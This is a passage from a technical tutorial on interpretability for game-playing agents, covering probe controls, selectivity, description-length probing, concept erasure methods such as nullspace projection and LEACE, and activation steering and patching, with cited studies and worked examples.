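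For an agent with memory, the control label can depend on a short stretch of history. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They tracked how decodable twelve linguistic properties became while two language models trained, measuring decodability by selectivity instead of the raw probe score. For the properties that concerned pairs or triples of adjacent words, they drew a random label for each pair or triple. In a game, one could draw a random goal for each combination of the rival's last two or three moves. A good score on this control would show that the activations retain those moves, though an agent might keep only what it inferred from them.

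Another problem is that successive states of a game resemble each other and often share a label. If each rival keeps one goal for a whole episode of 50 steps, a test set of 100 episodes contains 5,000 states but only 100 independent goals. If the probe tends to be right or wrong for an entire episode, the standard error of a 50% score is 5 percentage points, not the 0.7 that 5,000 independent states would give. Any activation that drifts slowly can also correlate with the goals by chance.

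Shuffling labels between whole episodes shows how well the probe could score by luck. Each episode keeps its states in order but takes the full label sequence from another episode of the same length. This breaks the connection between labels and activations while leaving each as persistent as before. The researcher repeats the shuffle a few hundred times, refits the probe each time, and compares the real score with the spread of shuffled scores. If the real score lies inside that spread, there are too few episodes to conclude anything.

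If most rivals attack late in the game, a probe can also predict "attacking" better than chance from a layer that encodes only the step number. A control for this shuffles labels among states at the same step of different episodes. The shuffle preserves each step's mix of labels, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the step number, but not information specific to an episode.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested a control of this kind on language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. Their data resemble game data, with long sequences, strongly correlated neighbouring positions and a label whose frequency changes along the sequence. They copied the activations from one point in the written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately.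 The label recorded whether the model then answered correctly, and it did so more often with activations from early points.

They trained linear probes on 25 tasks and built two controls. The first gave each position in the sequence a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang had done for words. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

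| Model | Real labels | Random label per place | Labels shuffled within a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

For Llama, position in the reasoning accounts for about 0.05 of the probe's 0.34 margin over chance. The rest comes from differences between states at the same position, and this selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The control probes reused a regularisation setting that Mehrafarin and Konstas had tuned on the real labels, which favours the real probes. Tuning the control probes separately might have raised their scores a little.

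These controls don't replace the observation baseline. A linear probe can often predict a rival's real goal from the rival's coordinates without memorising anything, but goals assigned to squares at random are much harder to predict. Selectivity will therefore be high even if the layer encodes only the rival's position.

### Keeping episodes and opponents apart

If a researcher assigns states to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test state will have a neighbour from the same episode in the training set. The probe can then score well by giving each test state its neighbour's label. Assigning whole episodes to one set or the other prevents this. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions of each task into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. Their Llama data contained 1.77 million states per layer but only 9,120 questions, so a split by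 state would have made the test set look far more independent than it was.

Splitting the data by opponent is a stricter test than splitting it by episode. Suppose all the games come from ten aggressive and ten cautious scripted opponents. Even if no episode appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise each of the twenty opponents by its quirks and attach the right label. Holding out some opponents tests whether the activations encode aggression in a form that generalises to new ones. With only three or four held out, the result depends heavily on which ones they are, so the researcher should rotate the group until every opponent has been held out once.

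The reasoning study gives a rough idea of the drop to expect. Llama probes averaged an AUC of 0.84 on new questions from their own task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type (such as arithmetic or logic) and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. The 0.84 is correct for the original task, but part of what the probes learned applied only to that task. A claim about "aggression" in general would need the probe's score on unseen opponents.

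### Untrained networks and larger probes

An untrained network of the same architecture shows how much a probe can recover before the network has learned anything. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word representations through context layers with random weights, and a linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained context layers, so the trained figures alone would greatly overstate what training contributed. Selectivity differed more between the untrained and trained layers, at 20.6 for the untrained one and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained ones.

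A probe's accuracy on a reset network depends heavily on how much of the network the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang's untrained layers still received trained word representations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset every weight of the language model GPT-2, and the accuracy of a linear probe for parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. Always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.6%, so the probe could still read some information from the fully reset network.

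Both kinds of reset are useful for an agent that has a visual encoder followed by a memory, because resetting all the weights measures the whole effect of training, while resetting only the memory's weights measures the effect of training on the memory. The untrained versions should process recordings of the trained agent's games, because an agent with random weights would wander about and play a different kind of game.

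Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which networks were trained on data where the property of interest never varied. The equivalent for a game is a second agent trained only against rivals that all had the same goal. If a probe on this agent can decode a rival's goal in games where goals vary, then an agent does not need to train against rivals with different goals for their goals to be decodable.

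Probes of increasing capacity show what form the information takes. The researcher starts with a linear probe, adds a small hidden layer, then enlarges that layer, and reports real and control scores at each size. If the real score rises while the control score stays low, the network probably encodes the variable non-linearly. If both rise together, the larger probe may be learning more by itself.

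Results are often less clear in practice. Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' activations together through a single matrix of weights. But the hidden layer also raised the control score from 82.4% to 93.0%. When they chose the settings with selectivity in mind, the bilinear probe reached 91.0% and the hidden-layer probe 90.5%, so the more complex probe's apparent advantage disappeared, although a probe with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%.

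*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the answers to simple word tasks could be read from the activations of six language models. One task asked for the first letter of a word. In one version of Gemma 2, reading the activations through the model's own output layer put the right letter among the top ten guesses in only 8% of cases. A probe with a hidden layer reached 91%, and its control reached 35%. A linear readout would have missed this information, and the gap between the probe and its control makes it unlikely that the probe learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the activations.

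### False alarms and negative scores

Nadaf also found six false alarms in a task where models had to name the typical colour of an object. The probe's top ten guesses included the right colour in 82–88% of cases in all six models, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88–99%. Common colours are few, so ten guesses cover most of them whatever the object. A high score is therefore not enough to show that the activations encode colour. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05 before calling anything decodable, and rejected all six results.

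A researcher can easily make the same mistake in a game with five possible goals by counting the probe as right whenever the true goal is among its top three guesses. A probe that guesses at random would then score 60%.

Nadaf's control score reflects how well a probe can do from label frequencies alone, because the colour probes met entirely new objects at test time and could not have memorised those objects' random labels. Hewitt and Liang's control score measures memorising, because their test text mostly reused words from the training text. A researcher who gives each whole episode a random label and then splits by episode gets a control of Nadaf's kind, and should not report it as a measure of the probe's capacity to memorise.

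Selectivity can also be negative, and you can't tell why from the number alone. On a task about judging causes, the Qwen probe of Mehrafarin and Konstas had an AUC of 0.524 and a selectivity of −0.021 against random labels fixed for each position in the sequence. The AUC on the real labels was barely above chance, so the linear probe could find almost nothing.

But Hewitt and Liang's probe for grammatical dependence also had a negative selectivity, −0.7, with an accuracy of 92.3%. Their control for this task was easy because each word type followed one of three randomly assigned rules, always pointing to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe can score higher on such a control even when the network encodes a lot about grammar. The same kind of probe scored about six points lower on the untrained layers, which suggests that ELMo had learned something about sentence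 structure. Selectivity should therefore be reported with the accuracies on both the task and the control.

### Objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang said that a control task, by construction, can be learned only by the probe itself. Li and colleagues tested this by running the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 with trained weights and with reset weights. A linear probe learned 48.8% of the random tags from the trained network but only 35.8% from the reset one. A probe with a hidden layer learned 69.6% and 45.7%. The probes were the same for both networks, so the control score must also depend on the representation. To recall a word's random tag, the probe has to recognise the word, and some representations make that easier.

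Selectivity can mislead when comparing layers of an agent. A layer that copies the board makes it easy for a probe to memorise a random label for each position, so its selectivity will be low. A later layer that has discarded the exact position will have higher selectivity, even if it encodes no more about the opponent. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same layer. Hewitt and Liang did compare layers, but this was fair because they used the difference in selectivity to study how easily a probe could recover word identity from each.

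Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. In their information-theoretic view, a probe learning a task is no different from a representation encoding the answer, so there is no reason to penalise a probe for learning. They also pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task has no learned parameters. It looks up each word's label from training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

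They proposed replacing the control task with a control function c, which strips the representation R down to something the researcher considers trivial. The quantity of interest is then the gain,

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the property being probed and I is mutual information. In their experiments, c reduced each word's representation to the identity of the word, so G measured what the context added. For an agent, c could reduce the activations to the rival's current position, which makes the gain a close relative of the baselines drawn from the visible game.

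The choice between selectivity and gain may matter less than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two criteria have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, and should therefore favour the same probes. Its experiments give this only modest support. Across English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation between accuracy-based selectivity and cross-entropy gain was between 0.09 and 0.16. The accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly.

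Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure the probe's effort along with its success. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, which takes fewer bits the better the predictions are. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

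L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the true labels of the next one.

For example, suppose we have one state from each of 1,000 episodes, with two possible goals. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe trained on them gives the true goal a probability of 0.8, the next 100 labels take 32 bits. If the probe trained on those 200 gives it 0.9, the last 800 take 122 bits, for a total of 254. Suppose that probes on another layer stay at chance until they are trained on 200 episodes, and then also reach 0.9. Their total is 322 bits. The final probes are equally good on both layers, but the shorter code shows that the goal is easier to extract from the first.

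On ELMo's context-independent word representations, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 thousand bits against 173 thousand for the real tags. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

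Description length is probably the best single measure of how readable a variable is, but Belinkov notes that it still varies with the researcher's choice of probe and dataset. With game data, each block should consist of whole episodes. Otherwise the probe will be trained on near-copies of the states it is tested on, and the measured description length will be too low.

### What a probe that passes has established

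If a probe for a rival's goal beats the baselines and the controls, works on opponents it was not trained on, does much better on the trained agent than on an untrained copy, and yields a short code, then the goal is decodable and training has made it easier to decode. But none of these checks involves the agent's choice of action, so the agent may still ignore the goal, as the coin collector could ignore which door its neighbour was heading for.

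The studies Belinkov reviews disagree about how well decoding a property predicts whether the network uses it. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that networks were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if its description length was short. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found that the features probes decoded well did not match those that mattered when they trained the network further on the same task.

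A successful probe may rely on a direction in activation space that the network doesn't use. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the activation pattern that distinguished the two kinds of state. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the same direction. The directions differ because a classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise.

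## Removing the information and watching what breaks

Researchers test whether an agent needs the information a probe decodes by deleting that information while the agent plays and measuring what changes. This is called ablation. If the agent relies on an estimate of its rival's goal, deleting the estimate should make it play worse. If its play stays the same, it probably didn't need the estimate.

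Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed all the information about the goal and nothing else. Common methods often leave some of that information in place or remove other information too.

### Deleting the probe's direction

The simplest method deletes whatever the probe reads. Scale the probe's weight vector to length 1 and call it ŵ. The researcher subtracts from each activation vector h its component along ŵ,

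h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,

and lets the agent compute its action from h′. If the probe has a row of weights for each of two goals, ŵ points along the difference between the rows. For the two-door probe described earlier, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), ŵ is about (0.71, −0.71), and the activations (1.5, 0.5) become (1, 1). The probe's scores are then 0 for left and 0.5 for right, and they would be the same for any other activations, so the probe always answers "right".

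*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-coordinate example to explain why disabling a probe doesn't remove the information. Let y be 1 if the rival is heading left and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the layer stores y twice, so that its activation is h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe is now useless, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can read y from the second copy without error.

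Suppose an agent's network holds two copies of its rival's goal and we remove the first. The agent's play will collapse if its next layer reads that copy, but won't change if the layer reads the second. The goal is still available in the network in both cases, so neither result shows whether the agent could play without that information.

Jiang tested whether trained networks behave like this. The networks track formal sequences, so they have to keep a hidden variable up to date from their history, but they don't play games or face opponents. In the Parity task, the network reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S₃, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the network outputs the current arrangement. In Dyck, it outputs how deeply nested the current position is in a string of brackets. Jiang trained five kinds of small network, including Transformers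 (the architecture of most language models) and recurrent networks, four times each on each task. Each of these networks had four layers of 128 activations. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M.

Deleting the probe's direction removed almost none of the information. On Dyck, a probe on the Transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000 before the deletion, and a refitted probe had 1.000 afterwards. On Parity, accuracy on the last layer of a small Mamba network was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 training runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Deleting every direction in the probe's weights instead of just one didn't stop a refitted probe from recovering the information.

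The networks' own accuracy fell by close to a third on Dyck but by no more than 4.9% on Parity and S₃. It would be easy to conclude that the networks need nesting depth and can manage without parity, but the refitted probes could still read both. (An appendix gives larger losses for Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, so the size of the Parity effect is uncertain. The refitting result doesn't depend on it.)

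### Erasing until no linear probe works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a more thorough deletion called iterative nullspace projection. The nullspace of a probe is the set of activation vectors to which its weights respond with zero. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the variable from the activations.
2. Project every activation vector onto the probe's nullspace, which deletes the directions the probe used.
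3. Train a new probe on the result, and delete its directions as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The deleted directions span a subspace, which the researcher then removes inside the running network. Jiang did this and compared the damage with the damage from removing random subspaces of the same size, because removing dozens of arbitrary directions can itself do harm. Jiang reports losses as (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance), so a loss of 1 means that accuracy has fallen to chance.

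On Parity and S₃, nine of the ten combinations of task and small network had losses between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing random subspaces caused losses of at most 0.04. Variables that had seemed unimportant when Jiang deleted one direction now appeared to account for most of the performance on the task. The table gives the averages for the two pretrained models.

| Model and task | Directions deleted | Refitted probe's accuracy | Loss, targeted deletion | Loss, random deletion |
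|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Parity | 140 | 0.981 → 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba, Parity | 255 | 0.980 → 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia, Dyck | 256 | 0.985 → 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba, Dyck | 256 | 0.987 → 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

Targeted and random deletion had clearly different effects on Parity. On Dyck, much of Pythia's loss may come simply from the size of the deletion, since 256 directions are a third of the layer. In the small Transformer, deleting 100 of the 128 directions caused a loss of 0.93 on Dyck when the directions were targeted and 0.59 when they were random. Deleting only 32 gives a much more informative comparison, with losses of 0.83 for targeted directions and 0.04 for random ones.

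Only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 deleted directions, so Jiang describes the losses as a lower bound on the loss that complete erasure would cause. That is right only if the deleted directions carried nothing else the network needed.

One small Mamba network showed the opposite pattern on Parity. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, about chance, yet the network lost no accuracy. The network evidently didn't need linearly readable parity at that layer.

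### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used nullspace projection to test whether the language model BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer and measured how much the accuracy of BERT's word predictions fell. They also measured how much the predicted distribution over words changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

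The experiment had two controls. One deleted the same number of random directions. The other gave the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retrained only the part after the deletion. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the deletion also removed something else.

BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%, and its last layer has 768 activations. The table gives four of the six tested properties.

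| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
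| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The part-of-speech result is the most convincing, because the targeted deletion did far more damage than the random one and restoring the label repaired that damage. The dependency result is weak evidence, since the deletion removed nearly the whole layer and a random deletion was almost as harmful. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but erasing it did no harm. We would expect the same pattern from an agent that encodes a rival's goal in its activations but doesn't use it.

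Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to establish a general relationship. A null result also applies only to the layer tested. When the words to be predicted were hidden from BERT, erasing phrase boundaries from its middle layers did reduce accuracy.

### LEACE and the size of the edit

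Nullspace projection can delete far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. To erase a rival's goal from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make the average for "left" equal to the average for "right". LEACE makes the smallest edit that does this, measured by mean squared distance:

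r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

The edit first subtracts the overall average E[X] from the activations and multiplies by W, which "whitens" them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. P then keeps only the part correlated with the variable, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the edit subtracts the result from the original activations. When h = (y, y) and the two goals are equally common, the class averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1). LEACE sends every activation vector to the overall average, (0.5, 0.5), which erases both copies of y.

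*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a variable with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space. This doesn't contradict Jiang, who deleted the direction of the probe's weights, which usually differs from the direction between the class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the class averages protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the remaining information less. According to *MidSteer* (2026), this projection is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have already been centred and whitened.

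The choice of removal method can change the conclusion about where a model relies on a property. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left the property partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

This also affects Jiang's results for Parity. The task has only two labels, so LEACE would need to remove only one direction to make parity linearly unreadable in the data used to fit it. Nullspace projection deleted between 66 and 100 directions on average, depending on the kind of small network. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would help show how much of the loss comes from removing parity itself.

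LEACE changes activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing and uses it to remove part-of-speech information from several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method that ignores correlations between activations raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

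### What linear erasure leaves behind

These methods guarantee only that linear probes can't read the information, not that it is gone. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still got 85.0% right.

The rival whose goal depends on the combination of its flag and its starting side is an extreme case. If a layer stores the two facts separately, the average activations are the same for rivals going north and rivals going south. LEACE would remove nothing, and the agent's next layer could still combine the facts to compute the goal. Among red-flag rivals, though, a linear probe could predict the goal perfectly from the side. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that erasure over a whole dataset may not hold within subgroups, and they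 sometimes train each round's probe on a single subgroup to reduce this problem.

Researchers have also tried to erase non-linear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a non-linear probe to edit the activations. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that all of its methods for erasing quadratic information backfired in some way, and recommends using them cautiously. It found LEACE reliable. Jiang cites a 2022 finding by Ravfogel and colleagues that blocking one kind of non-linear probe did not stop another kind from recovering the information.

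*LEACE* conjectures that general non-linear erasure is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. Researchers who study games have this knowledge because they control the simulator. They can cut the link between the rival's goal and the agent's input, for example by replacing the rival's recorded movements with those of a rival whose goal they chose at random. This removes the information no matter how the network would have encoded it.

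### Deleting the agent's own plan

Erasure can also remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on features that only correlate with its target, even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages those other features. In their experiments, nullspace projection removed more of the information needed for the main task as the correlation rose, and eventually reduced the main classifier to random guessing. This can happen even if the classifier never used the deleted concept, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that it did.

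In competitive games, an agent's plan is often correlated with its rival's goal. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, r for the rival's goal and p for the agent's plan, each either 1 (north) or −1 (south). The agent usually avoids its rival, so p is the opposite of r in 90% of games. LEACE has to make the average of p the same for both values of r, so it changes (r, p) to (0, p + 0.8r). This shrinks the plan to a fifth of its original size when the agent avoids its rival and makes it 1.8 times as large when it doesn't. The agent might then play badly because its later layers can't use the altered plan properly, even if it formed that plan without considering the rival.

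The best remedy is to fit the eraser on games designed so that the agent's best destination doesn't depend on the rival's goal, perhaps by placing walls. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes another option, SPLINCE, which stops linear probes from recovering the erased information while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. The agent's plan could serve as that label. But if the agent formed the plan from its estimate of the rival, protecting the plan also protects an effect of the estimate, and the test will understate how much the agent needs the estimate.

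Researchers can also adapt Elazar and colleagues' second control by giving the agent its rival's true goal after the deletion and retraining only the later layers. But the retrained layers may learn to use the goal in ways the original agent never did. In BERT, supplying the label after erasure often raised accuracy above its original level, and supplying it without erasure raised accuracy by three to four points.

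### New observations restore the information

A recurrent agent, such as the Overcooked agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues studied, can re-estimate its partner's speed from the partner's next few actions if a researcher deletes that information from its hidden state only once. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) found that the hidden states of trained recurrent agents carry a great deal of information about the posterior over hidden variables, and that the network updates this information at every step.

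*Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trained recurrent agents to control simulated robots with different bodies, then replaced their hidden states with zeros for the first 100 steps of each episode. The agents performed poorly during those steps but afterwards regained their usual reward per step. Averaging reward over a long episode could therefore make such a deletion seem almost harmless.

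Information erased from one layer of a network can also reappear in later layers. After Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it. *LEACE* deals with this by fitting an eraser to the first layer, applying it, and then fitting the next layer's eraser to the resulting activations.

For an agent with memory, the researcher should apply the eraser at every step. The eraser also needs refitting, because an agent without the estimate will play differently and reach situations that were rare in the original recordings. The researcher can let the ablated agent play a batch of games, fit a new eraser on them, and repeat until a newly trained probe stays at chance.

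Even this fails if the current observation reveals the variable. An agent that can see its rival's position will recompute it at every step, so the researcher also has to mask the position in the input. Filling the masked entries with zeros is risky, since zeros may mean "top left corner" to the network. Substituting the track of a rival from another game is safer, and masking an equally large but irrelevant part of the input is a useful control. (Some agents have a separate opponent-model input, which researchers can simply set to zero.)

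Masking the agent's observations can't by itself show that it has an opponent model, because an agent that only reacts to its rival's position will also play worse. A second experiment can leave the current observation intact and erase only the estimate of the rival carried in memory. This should not affect a purely reactive agent, but an agent with an opponent model should play worse when earlier evidence matters, such as at the start of a new round, before the rival has moved.

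### Which decisions should change

Average return, the mean total reward an agent collects per game, is an imprecise measure of a deletion's effect. Suppose one decision in twenty depends on the rival's goal, and erasing the information about that goal cuts the agent's success on those decisions from 90% to 50%. Its overall success falls by only two percentage points, which is easy to miss among the random variation between games. Return can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rival, for instance because the agent starts bumping into walls.

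Elazar and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they hid the words that BERT had to predict. Erasing part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The model relied on this information mainly where the part of speech narrows the choice to a few words.

The researcher should therefore specify in advance which decisions are opponent-dependent, meaning that the best action changes with the rival's hidden goal even when everything the agent currently sees stays the same. In the game with apples and pears, choosing which food to run for before the rival moves is opponent-dependent, but steering round a wall on the way isn't. For each kind of decision, the researcher can measure how often the agent chooses the best action and how far the deletion moves its action probabilities, using the same divergence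 as for BERT. Deletion doesn't show whether the agent would follow a different estimate of the rival's goal. Researchers test that by steering the activations towards another goal.

### A procedure for testing need

1. **Ablate.** Fit the eraser on games in which the rival's goal is independent of the agent's plan, and apply it at every step, with the input masked if the observation reveals the goal. Test every layer instead of only the one where the probe works best. On Dyck, Jiang's probes were most accurate at the last layer of Mamba-130M, but deleting the probe's direction there cost less than 1% of accuracy, against 46% four layers earlier. The probe and the eraser must also act on the same activations. Mamba's layers return their output in two parts, and a researcher who probes one part and edits their sum will be comparing different quantities.

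2. **Refit.** Train a new linear probe and a small non-linear one on fresh games played by the ablated agent. If the linear probe still beats the baseline, the deletion was incomplete, and unchanged play is no evidence that the agent can do without the goal. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the agent may still be using the goal in that form.

3. **Compare with random subspaces.** Delete random subspaces with the same number of directions at the same layer and steps. If n of N random deletions do at least as much damage as the targeted one, the p-value is (n + 1)/(N + 1). With 20 random subspaces, it can't go below about 0.048. Jiang used 500 random directions for the single-direction tests, which allows values down to 0.002.

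4. **Compare the two kinds of decision.** Suppose the targeted deletion cuts the agent's success by 37 points on opponent-dependent decisions and 2 points on the others, while random deletions cut it by 2 points and 1 point. The excess loss on opponent-dependent decisions is (37 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 34 points, which is good evidence that the agent needs the goal to make them. If the targeted deletion costs 30 points on both kinds, it has probably damaged the agent's ability to play at all.

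## Changing the agent's estimate and watching what it does

Deleting an estimate tests whether an agent needs it. Replacing it with a different one is a stronger test, because the researcher can predict what the agent should do if it uses the estimate. Suppose a network's activations encode that a rival is heading left, and a researcher edits them to encode "right". An agent that uses the estimate should then choose the action that suits a rival heading right. Damage to a network often makes an agent play badly, but it rarely makes the agent choose the action that fits the edited estimate.

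### Three ways to edit activations

Steering adds a vector v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The vector often comes from a probe's weights. The two-door probe described earlier had the row (1, −1) for left and (−1, 1) for right, and it gave left a probability of 0.82 for the activations (1.5, 0.5). Adding half the difference between the rows, 0.5 × (−2, 2), turns the activations into (0.5, 1.5), and the probe now gives right a probability of 0.92. So far, this shows only that the edit changed the probe's reading. The real test is whether the agent changes its action.

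Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a language model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling the location. In a game, the researcher could take activations from an episode where the rival was heading right (the source) and insert them into an episode where it was heading left (the base).

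An interchange intervention replaces only the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable, then compares the action with the one the swap should produce. (Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.) For a single direction v of length 1, the formula is

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b)v,

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. Take (1.5, 0.5) as the base, (0.2, 1.4) as the source, and the two-door probe's direction (0.71, −0.71) as v. The result is (0.4, 1.6). The difference between its two numbers, −1.2, comes from the source, while their sum, 2.0, comes from the base. If the layer encodes the agent's own position in the sum, the swap leaves it alone.

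Researchers can also train the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which freezes the network and adjusts v, or a set of directions, to make the swap produce the predicted output as often as possible. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction.

### A corridor game worked through

Suppose two agents stand at the bottom of a board with three corridors, each with a prize at the end. The rival is faster and takes the same corridor in every round of an episode, so the tested agent should go for the better prize in the other two. Both agents return to the bottom at the start of each round, and the current observation doesn't show which corridor the rival takes, so the tested agent has to remember it from earlier rounds.

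In one layout, the prizes are worth 3 on the left, 2 in the centre and 1 on the right. The rival has been going left, so the agent usually goes to the centre. The researcher steers the agent's memory towards "the rival goes to the centre". If the agent uses this estimate, it should go left.

Two common measures compare the agent's action probabilities p before the edit with its probabilities p′ afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

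KL(p′‖p) = Σ p′(a) ln(p′(a)/p(a)),

with the sum running over the actions a. The total variation distance is ½ Σ |p′(a) − p(a)|, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no action. The table gives made-up results for four cases.

| Edit | Left | Centre | Right | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Rival goes to the centre" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
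| Vector for an unrelated variable | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows have the same KL divergence and total variation distance, although only the second moves the agent to the predicted corridor. Both metrics measure how much the agent's behaviour changed, but not whether it changed as predicted. The researcher should also report the share of rounds in which the edit moves the agent to the predicted action. If the agent was going to the centre in 200 rounds and the edit sends it left, as predicted, in 150 of them, the share is 75%.

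Adding a random vector of the same size shows how often any disturbance that large changes what the agent does. If random vectors send the agent left in 12 of the 200 rounds, or 6%, the real vector does so 69 percentage points more often. The researcher should use many random vectors, added at the same layer and steps as the real one, because a single one might have a large effect by chance.

A vector that sends the agent left might still encode only "go left" and nothing about the rival. To check this, the researcher can swap the prizes, so that the right corridor is worth 3 and the left is worth 1, and use a rival that has been going right. The agent again starts out going to the centre. Steering towards "the rival goes to the centre" should now send it right, whereas a vector that only encodes "go left" would send it left in both layouts.

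### Replacing a Sokoban agent's plan

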